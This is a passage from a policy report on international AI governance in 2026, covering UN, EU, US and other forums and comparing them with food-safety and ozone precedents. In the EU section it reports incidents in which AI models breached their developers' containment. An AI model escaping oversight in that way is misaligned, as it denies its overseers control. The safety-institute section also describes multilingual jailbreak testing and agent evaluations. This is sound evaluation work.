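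This would be the first text from the process that governments have accepted. It could give some of the Panel's findings the political backing that climate findings get when governments approve an IPCC summary, without letting any government edit the Panel's report. It could also share a weakness of IPCC summaries, since a text that every government must accept may include only points that no government objects to.

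The timetable makes it harder to base the text on new evidence. The Panel's second report is due in May, the same month as the Dialogue. If the co-chairs try to settle the common understandings before the New York session, governments will work from the 2026 report and any thematic briefs the Panel has issued by then. Continuing the consultations into the summer would give governments a few months to use the new report. Alternatively, the Panel could publish its main findings early.

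The Dialogue's future after 2027 is uncertain. The UN calls it a recurring annual mechanism, but the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and the specialists who met in July understood the mandate to cover only one more session. The UN is also changing its leadership, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) warns that a new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue less priority. The Secretary-General could not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it.

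### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The signatories included Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founding group includes more African countries than the July specialists suggested when they spoke of few African participants.

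Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement soon after, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of them to approve the agreement, through the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress. Signing usually signals only an intention to join, so the others may still have to complete their own approval procedures.

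The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. China also wants it to help developing countries build AI capacity, which matches what governments asked for at the UN.

It is unclear whether the organisation will have an expert body, as neither EconoTimes nor Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) mentions one. The organisation will need technical advice, because officials cannot harmonise standards without engineers. Its members could use the UN AI Panel's assessments, which would help the organisation and the UN work from the same facts. If the host country supplied most of the experts instead, governments outside the organisation would have reason to doubt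 the experts' independence.

Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference that the organisation was a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Chinese president Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. The UN leadership evidently does not treat the new organisation as a rival, at least in public.

### The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe

The G7, a small group of similar governments, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI and later a framework for reporting how they follow it. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the June summit in Évian, France, did not mention it. The leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, which covers age-appropriate AI systems and measures against AI-generated sexual abuse images. They also discussed supply chains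 and sharing information about incidents, and had lunch with the heads of several AI companies.

The OECD has had its greatest influence by defining terms. Its definition of an AI system shaped the one in EU law, and officials are encouraging others to adopt its taxonomy of AI incidents. This is slow work for specialists and attracts few ministers, but any forum that wants to compare incidents or risks needs shared definitions and categories.

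The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest in making binding law on AI. Its AI convention requires the countries that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The obligations are firmest for public authorities, and countries have more choice in how they deal with private companies. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention. *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the treaty text. Even a binding treaty depends on expert advice, because a judge or regulator must decide whether a particular system endangers someone's rights.

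On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed another agreement, the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the G7 and the Shanghai organisation, the G20 includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either government could weaken the text. The independent checks would create the most work for experts, since someone would have to decide what to check and how.

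### Are there too many forums?

Over roughly six weeks in summer 2026, governments could attend the G7 summit, an American summit on technology supply chains, the Global Dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva and the Shanghai conference. A ministry with three people working on AI could not have prepared properly for all of them.

Critics also worry that, with so many forums, a government can choose the one whose advice suits it. One that finds the Panel's warnings about autonomous systems inconvenient can put its effort into a forum that mostly discusses access and growth. At a June summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chips and minerals, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. This makes sense for a country that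 wants technology from both sides, but it also shows that neither membership requires a government to give up much.

So far, governments seem to be choosing between forums more for the commitments they offer than for their science. The July specialists thought that accounts of AI risk were converging across forums, partly because of major reports such as the UN AI Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. They also noted that the Safety Report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and effects on whole systems) appear in Chinese law. Governments could begin choosing between rival sets of facts if the Shanghai organisation or another forum sets up its own assessment panel.

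The argument for having many forums is that each can specialise. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* argues that the UN, smaller groups of governments and private initiatives can all do useful work, and that the UN can include countries the others leave out. Chatham House similarly argues that small coalitions can make progress on watermarks for AI-generated content or on detecting deepfakes without waiting for the rest of the world. Rivalry between the great powers may also benefit other countries. According to the July specialists, Chinese developers' open models have done more for other countries' capacity than China's diplomatic commitments have. But they also feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would together deepen the division into two camps.

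Chatham House wants the UN to connect these efforts through a "Dialogue of Dialogues". In Geneva this was the name of a session that drew together the two days' discussions, so it is more an idea than an institution. Costa Rica made the most concrete suggestion for it, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but share terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in many languages.

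Something like this would answer much of the criticism. Having six forums is harmful mainly if they mean different things by "serious incident". Specialisation alone has not produced agreement on terms, since diplomats at the February meeting still described the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap.

### Proposals for a stronger agency

Some people want an international body with real authority over AI, and they usually look to nuclear power or aviation for a model.

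PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) compares AI oversight with nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI equivalent would need experts who could enter a data centre and establish what a company was training there. It would also need an agreed measure of which models are dangerous, but AI models have no measure comparable to the weight of uranium. A company can also copy a finished model far more easily than anyone can move a reactor.

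The main objection is that the United States and China would have to let inspectors into their laboratories. PassBlue accepts that neither shows much willingness to do this, but replies that nuclear safeguards looked just as impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually decided that each would rather see what the other was doing.

The IAEA is a less encouraging precedent for an AI agency than it seems, because its full inspections mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons programmes outside those inspections. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except the United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading models.

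At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Chatham House mentions as a model, governments agree on common standards, national authorities apply them to airlines and aircraft, and ICAO audits the national authorities. An AI agency of this kind would need engineers to write the standards and auditors who could tell whether a national regulator was enforcing them. Washington and Beijing might find such an agency easier to accept because no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory.

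The main difficulty here is scientific. Aviation standards rest on decades of accident investigations, but tests of AI models have the weaknesses that the UN AI Panel described, so a dangerous model might meet a safety standard based on them. Many countries also have no AI regulator for the agency to audit.

*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the United Nations University, rejected copying any existing agency. It argued that the UN had too little technical capacity to regulate advanced AI and should focus on building norms and consensus. A body with that role needs experts mainly for assessments, and the UN has since created something similar with the Panel and the Dialogue. An obvious objection is that developers and governments can ignore norms with few consequences.

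Aviation looks like the more practical starting point of the two stronger models, because governments could begin with a common system of incident reports. They could do this without foreign inspectors or fully developed testing methods, and over time the reports would give experts the evidence they need to write standards.

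## When expert findings trigger official action

Governments don't have to act on reports from the UN AI Panel. In a few other fields, they have agreed in advance that an expert finding will trigger a legal or administrative step. They have done this longest in food safety and ozone layer protection. The EU's AI law includes a similar link, and an American executive order of June 2026 creates a looser one.

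### Ractopamine and the vote of 69 to 67

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Traces stay in the meat, so importing countries have to decide how much residue to accept.

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent scientists, assesses such traces for the UN's food and health agencies. It reviews studies that manufacturers and governments submit and estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. It then proposes a limit for each kind of tissue, which should keep consumers below that intake. For ractopamine, the committee set the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult.

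Governments in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, decide whether to adopt the proposed limits. Countries do not have to change their laws to match these standards, but the standards matter in trade disputes. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, a country whose food rules follow Codex is presumed to comply with trade law. A country with stricter rules has to justify them with a scientific risk assessment.

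The ractopamine limits reached the last of Codex's eight procedural steps in 2008 and then stalled for four years. According to FAO, the Commission asked the experts in 2009 to review new Chinese data on residues in pig tissue. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), the EU first tried to stop the limits in a specialist committee and then blocked them in the Commission. The United States wanted the limits adopted, so this account comes from the EU's opponent in the dispute.

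In July 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The limits are 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. At the muscle limit, a 60-kilogram adult would have to eat six kilograms of pork a day to take in 60 micrograms of the drug.

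The experts had finished their assessment by then, but the EU did not accept that the science was settled. Its own food safety authority had found too little data to propose any limit and could not rule out a risk to health, according to the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012). The authority had looked at much the same evidence as the joint committee, which had derived its acceptable intake from a study of six healthy men, but thought the study was too small for that purpose.

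A vote among governments, many with money at stake, could not resolve that disagreement. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada. The EU and China, on the losing side, both banned their farmers from using the drug. In USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American delegation presented the session as an affirmation of science. The Council of the EU (2012) regretted that the limits were adopted by a two-vote majority instead of by consensus, which it considered a fundamental principle of Codex.

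Agri-Pulse (2012) expected the Codex vote to make bans on ractopamine easier to challenge at the WTO. But a country can lose such a case and keep its ban. In an earlier dispute over growth hormones in beef, which Codex had also approved by a narrow vote, the EU lost at the WTO in 1998 and accepted retaliatory tariffs instead of changing its law. A Codex standard can therefore expose a country that ignores the experts to tariffs, but it doesn't force the country to follow their advice.

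### How experts narrowed the exemptions for methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members rely on separate expert panels for atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel does the work closest to administration, because it judges whether substitutes are good enough and whether a country needs an exemption.

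Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical uses". In 1997 the Protocol's members agreed on two main tests for such a use. Losing the gas had to cause significant market disruption, and there had to be no alternative that was technically and economically feasible, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to the crop.

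A government that wants an exemption submits a nomination stating how much methyl bromide it needs, what for, and why no alternative will work. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005) is a guide to preparing one. The United States, for example, requested about 61.5 tonnes for cocoa beans in each of 2005 and 2006. One constraint it listed was that heat, the obvious substitute, does not suit foods high in fat or oil.

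The panel's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee checks each nomination and recommends an amount, and the Protocol's members decide. A government therefore cannot win an exemption just by saying that its farmers are a special case. Rules published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, also require the committee to state its assumptions and reasoning. If it proposes to cut or refuse a request, it should cite evidence and show where an alternative is feasible in similar circumstances, rather than just say that substitutes exist somewhere.

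American requests shrank steadily under this system. For 2009, the United States asked for 19.5% of the methyl bromide it had used in 1991, to cover 15 crops or uses, according to *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The Protocol's members allowed about 17%. *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* records a request for 15.7% for 2010, and the United States received about 13%.

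The experts deserve only part of the credit for this. The American government attributed the smaller requests to new alternatives on the market and "other factors", and the members negotiated the final amounts among themselves. But the committee's reviews gave other governments specific grounds for refusing part of a request, and requesting governments had to explain each year why an alternative that worked elsewhere would not work for their own growers.

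The system also had weaknesses. Most of the evidence came from the government that wanted the exemption. Governments quarrelled over the committee itself, and in July 2004 they met in Geneva for three days to review its membership, working methods and criteria. They had UNEP's *Membership of the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) for the meeting. Exemptions also outlasted the deadline by many years. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) dealt with requests that arrived almost two decades after the phase-out date. Fumigating goods for quarantine was never part of the phase-out, so a good deal of methyl bromide use fell outside these reviews.

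### The EU's scientific panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting AI experts' findings trigger official action. Article 68 requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel, and Article 90 governs the panel's formal warnings, called qualified alerts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

#### Who sits on it

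The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which it can renew. At least four-fifths of them, or 48, should be nationals of EU countries or associated European countries, according to the European Commission's call for experts (2025).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its members must be independent of AI providers for their whole term, a rule that covers contracts as well as jobs, and their declarations of interest are public (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

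#### What an alert requires

Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level
- a model meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category, whose providers have extra duties to test their models, reduce risks and report serious incidents.

The second ground partly concerns classification. The Act presumes a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also add a smaller model with comparable capabilities or impact. The panel might notice such a model before its provider acknowledges it.

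According to the European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. The panel sends it through a secure channel to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

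"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, which is sensible because the evidence dilemma would make most alerts too late if the panel had to prove that a model was dangerous. The need for 31 votes makes alerts harder to issue. This protects companies from alerts based on the worries of a few experts, but it could delay a warning that only a few specialists are able to assess.

#### What the Commission has to do

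After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, before using its powers in response to an alert, and must tell the Board about any measures it takes. But Article 90 permits the Commission to use these powers without requiring it to, so it can read an alert, disagree with it and take no action.

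The Commission may also lack the staff to do much more. When its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An alert about one complicated model could occupy a large part of that unit for weeks.

#### No known alert by late 2026

There was no public sign of a qualified alert by the end of November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 25 November without mentioning one.

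The panel had nevertheless contributed to what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. After models got out of their developers' control, panel members held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, and then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

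An alert would have added little here, since the incidents were already public and the Commission was already acting. Alerts should matter more when the experts know of a danger that officials have missed. However, the independence rule keeps the experts out of the companies where they would be most likely to see such a danger. They can ask the Commission to demand information, but they have to know roughly what to ask for.

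The panel was also very new. It first met in person on 23 November and was still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control, so its silence so far is weak evidence about whether the alert system works.

### What AI safety institutes can find out

The EU panel mostly judges evidence that others have produced, while AI safety institutes produce their own by testing models. A government with a good institute therefore need not rely only on what a company publishes.

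Ten of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's mission statement (2024) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

#### Three joint tests

The network's members have tested models together, mainly to learn whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way.

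The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise for the launch in 2024. They tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. The pilot was mostly a rehearsal, meant to find problems with the testing before anyone relied on the results. For example, the same model can get different scores if testers word a question differently or allow a different number of attempts.

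Singapore led a second exercise, which published its results in 2025. Testers gave two models translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, to see whether the models would help with crime, reveal private information or give in to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and they were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them. For a ministry that serves the public in Kiswahili, such results are more useful than a high score in English. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, which was useful, but it made enough mistakes that people still had to check its grades.

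The third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Testers examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information in one part and hacking skills in another. They found that they had to read the record of everything an agent did, because an agent can take unsafe steps and still reach a harmless result.

The first two exercises used models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. This was practical because no institute needed a company's permission, but it left out the most advanced closed models, which governments worry about most.

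#### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, noted that the group followed other bodies in dropping the word "safety".

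In its founding statement, the group aimed for "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", but under its narrower new name it concentrates on the science of measurement. Members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

Narrowing the network's work probably makes it easier for governments with different politics to remain members. They can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills while disagreeing about what to do with the result. The drawback is that a minister can learn from a shared test how a model scored but not what score should cause concern, and the network has no common threshold at which its members would act.

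#### The limits of voluntary access

The American institute's pre-release tests focus on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). US officials can learn something about national security from these tests, but little about whether a model treats people fairly when an office uses it to sort benefit claims.

Under a voluntary agreement, an institute can test only the models a company offers, and only for as long as the company allows. It may never see a model that the company uses only internally. A company that dislikes the findings can also offer less access next time, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The tests still have value, but a government should read "we found no serious problem" as applying only to one version of a model, tested under conditions its developer accepted.

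Policy specialists at a July 2026 meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, had similar concerns. They could see little of how leading developers manage risks internally beyond what the companies publish. Most wanted independent evaluators in addition to the safety institutes, and more data on how models behave in real use. Several also wanted continuous assessment, because models can change after release and a single test soon goes out of date.

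### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs officials to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

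The order divides the work as follows:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Lead the design of the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the framework and on which models to cover |
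| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Advises on the framework |
| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software weaknesses |

NIST houses the American AI safety institute but has the weakest position in this arrangement. The order does not name it among those the NSA director should consult about a particular model. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, was already running a voluntary testing programme when the order gave the decisions to the NSA. Tanner and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether the two arrangements would connect or run side by side.

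The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and can work with classified information, which is a reason to put it in charge. However, the threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not meet it.

#### Is it really voluntary?

The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. An earlier draft, which Trump withdrew hours before a signing ceremony in May, would have allowed 90 days of review instead of 30, but Just Security points out that the review would not have been mandatory either. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not have imposed licensing by order without an existing law to support it.

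In practice, companies have found the government hard to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

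That conclusion fits these two cases, but pressure works only on companies that need the American government's goodwill. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies wanting to be in Washington's "good graces", and China does not care about that. The framework also says that it does not restrict open models after their release.

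Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban would matter a good deal for the network. If American companies could not show a new model to the British institute, for example, the British government would have to rely on American findings, some of them classified.

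#### Who hears the findings first

By November the American institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The story raised concerns about the centre's independence.

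Presidents need to hear about dangerous models quickly, so contact with the White House is not in itself a fault, but outsiders cannot tell whether a finding changed on the way there. CAISSI does some of its work in public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that on 24 November CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting a task. Outsiders can use public methods to help judge a test's quality, but they would still need to see the results to know whether the government had acted sensibly on them.

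### What AI shares with food and ozone, and what it lacks

| | Food residues | Methyl bromide | EU scientific panel | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What experts measure | Micrograms per kilogram of food | Tonnes of gas per use, and whether substitutes work | Risks of many kinds, with no common unit | Hacking ability, on classified tests |
| Who holds most of the evidence | Manufacturers and governments | The government that wants an exemption | Developers | Developers |
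| What happens if nobody acts | National rules stay as they are | The ban applies | The model stays on the market | The developer releases the model |
| What a finding can lead to | A stronger case in a trade dispute | A smaller exemption, or none | An investigation, a fine or a recall | Early access for the government |

In AI, as in the older cases, experts depend on evidence from people with a stake in the result. Food and ozone experts have dealt with this partly by publishing their reasoning, so that a rival government or an outside scientist can challenge it. The methyl bromide committee issued long reports on each round of requests, such as the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006). The American framework lacks this protection because both its tests and its rules are secret. Some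 secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers and a published test is easier to train for, but neither reason justifies hiding which kinds of model the framework covers.

AI experts also lack a stable thing to measure. Just Security contrasts AI with medicine, where scientists can test a compound with a known formula. Ractopamine's formula was the same in 2012 as when the experts first assessed it, whereas a developer can alter a model in a few weeks. AI has no counterpart to the acceptable daily intake, either. Training computation is easy to count, but it measures an input and only loosely indicates how dangerous the resulting model is.

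The most important difference is probably who bears the burden of proof. The ban on methyl bromide applied unless a government could justify an exemption, so delay and missing evidence counted against people who wanted to use the gas. With AI, delay and missing evidence favour release, because the EU can act against a model only once it has grounds to do so, and the American order leaves the developer free to go ahead.

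Governments could copy the methyl bromide rule by requiring the developer of a very capable model to show, before release, that its safeguards are adequate. Experts would then check the developer's evidence and give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. This would be slower, would sometimes hold back a harmless model, and would need better tests than exist now. Because models change quickly, each approval would have to apply to a particular version and lapse when the developer altered it substantially.

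## What public-administration experts advise on AI

Safety institutes and the EU's scientific panel deal mainly with the companies that develop AI. Most public bodies will never develop a model, but many will buy one and use it to make decisions about people, which creates problems that testing the model cannot solve.

### Questions that remain after the software passes its tests

Spain's BOSCO program, which decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill, shows what can go wrong even with simple software that follows fixed rules. According to *Government automated decision making*, an article on the OECD's AI website, some people who might have qualified missed out because the discount was not automatic and they were unfamiliar with the online process. Testing the software would not have revealed this, because these people never reached it. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, also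 asked for the source code so it could check the program's rules, but the government refused. Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in 2025, about seven years after the group first asked.

A specialist in public administration would want answers to five questions before an office started using such a system:

- Who is responsible for it? A named official should have the authority to change the system or switch it off, and should answer for its results.
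- What legal power does it rest on? If the law requires an official to weigh each case, software that decides alone may be unlawful however accurate it is.
- Who buys it, and on what terms? The contract determines whether the office can see test results, keep its own data and change supplier.
- Who checks it? Someone outside the office needs access to its records, and the office has to keep records worth checking.
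- How can a person contest a result? They need to know that software was involved, get reasons they can understand, and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

Responsibility is probably the hardest of these to settle. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes three ways that delegating a task to software can weaken responsibility. So many people may contribute to a decision that none is clearly answerable for it. Officials may feel pressured to accept the software's suggestions, or may accept them because they do not understand how the software works. The paper argues that governments can restore some accountability by opening their systems to the public or to auditors. Auditors are most useful where records are too technical or too private for general release.

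### CEPA and its week in New York

The Committee of Experts on Public Administration (CEPA), which the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) set up in 2001, handles these questions at the UN. The Secretary-General nominates its members, and the Council appoints them to serve for four years in a personal capacity.

The committee meets once a year for five days and spends a small part of that time on AI. CEPA's *Programme of work* (2025) set aside one three-hour meeting for it, on the first afternoon of the April 2025 session. The members also had to discuss public finance, extreme heat, recruiting younger civil servants, and mental health in countries recovering from war. Twenty members attended in New York and one took part remotely, according to CEPA's *Report on the twenty-fourth session* (2025).

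The committee's most general advice is a set of 11 principles of effective governance, which the Council endorsed in 2018. The principles are grouped under effectiveness, accountability and inclusiveness, and include competence, transparency, independent oversight and non-discrimination. They apply to any public body and do not mention AI, but some have fairly clear consequences for it. Independent oversight, for instance, means that someone outside an office should also assess the software it uses.

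### How a long paper became one paragraph

CEPA's advice on AI began as a paper by two members, Patricia Arriagada Villouta of Chile and Carlos Santiso of France, with help from colleagues from Kazakhstan, Egypt and Morocco. According to the UN Economic and Social Council, Arriagada Villouta had been deputy head of Chile's national audit office and had run the Latin American association of such offices. That background may explain why auditors have such a large role in the advice.

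Outside specialists commented on the paper at the session. Suntharanurak (2025), in *Feedback on E/C.16/2025/4*, responded for Thailand's State Audit Office and supported several of the paper's proposals, including public registers of algorithms and "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which a person monitors a system and can step in but does not approve every decision. The paper also called for guidance from the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), to which national auditors belong. Suntharanurak wanted to go further, with protected budgets for auditing AI, donor-backed funds for poorer audit offices and a global audit protocol.

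Salem directs policy research at a school of government in Dubai. In *Role of Governments in ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems*, Salem doubted that auditors were enough and wanted schools of government and AI safety institutes to share the leading role. Public Services International, a federation of public-service unions, called for regulatory licensing of large language models, a right to human review of every administrative decision, and protection for staff who report harmful systems.

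The committee's own report devotes ten paragraphs to AI, with 12 measures for governments and three requests to INTOSAI. It keeps most of the paper's ideas but states them less specifically. It recommends public disclosure without mentioning registers, and "robust human oversight" without specifying how closely a person should supervise the system. It does recommend letting people challenge decisions, including in court, but it leaves out licensing, whistleblowers, protected audit budgets and AI safety institutes.

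The committee then drafted a resolution for the Council, with two paragraphs on AI. The first contained a request for governments to work with UN bodies to identify principles for regulating and using AI in the public sector, with safeguards for transparency, equity and public trust. The second contained the requests to INTOSAI.

Member states discussed the draft informally, and on 22 July a vice-president of the Council, Lok Bahadur Thapa of Nepal, submitted the revised text, ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025). It omitted the draft's first paragraph but kept the second almost word for word. The Council adopted it without a vote on 30 July as resolution 2025/31.

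| Stage | What it asked for on AI | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert paper | Detailed proposals, including registers of algorithms and guidance for auditors | |
| Session report, April 2025 | 12 measures for governments and three requests to INTOSAI | Registers, and the specific model of human supervision |
| Committee's draft resolution | Principles for governments' own use of AI, and the requests to INTOSAI | The 12 measures |
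| Council resolution, July 2025 | The requests to INTOSAI | The principles for governments |

Governments therefore dropped the paragraph addressed to themselves but kept the one for auditors. CEPA's *Report on the twenty-third session* (2024) shows that the previous year's resolution already asked governments to identify such principles, though without the words about safeguards. Delegates may have seen no need to repeat the request, or may not have wanted another UN text on AI while they were still negotiating the UN AI Panel. They also made changes on other subjects, such as removing a statement that attributed more frequent extreme heat to rising global temperatures. The documents do not show who asked for these changes.

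The shortening matters because busy officials are more likely to read a resolution than a committee report. Even CEPA's own leaflet, *Governance frameworks for an inclusive, sustainable future* (2026), reduces the AI advice to a single sentence, with the work of auditors as its only example. It omits the committee's recommendations for tests, purchasing rules and appeals.

### What the measures look like in practice

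The committee's first recommendation is a supervisory body at the centre of government to coordinate the use of AI, assess risks, enforce rules and train staff. Canada has something close to this. Its Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how federal departments operate, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 that gives departments common rules.

The Canadian directive also applies stricter oversight to riskier systems, which CEPA recommends too. A department answers a long questionnaire about what its system does and whom it affects, and the score places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision. This reserves the most expensive safeguards for the decisions that can do the most harm. However, departments score their own systems and have some reason to score them low. The directive requires them to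 publish the results, so outsiders can at least question a score.

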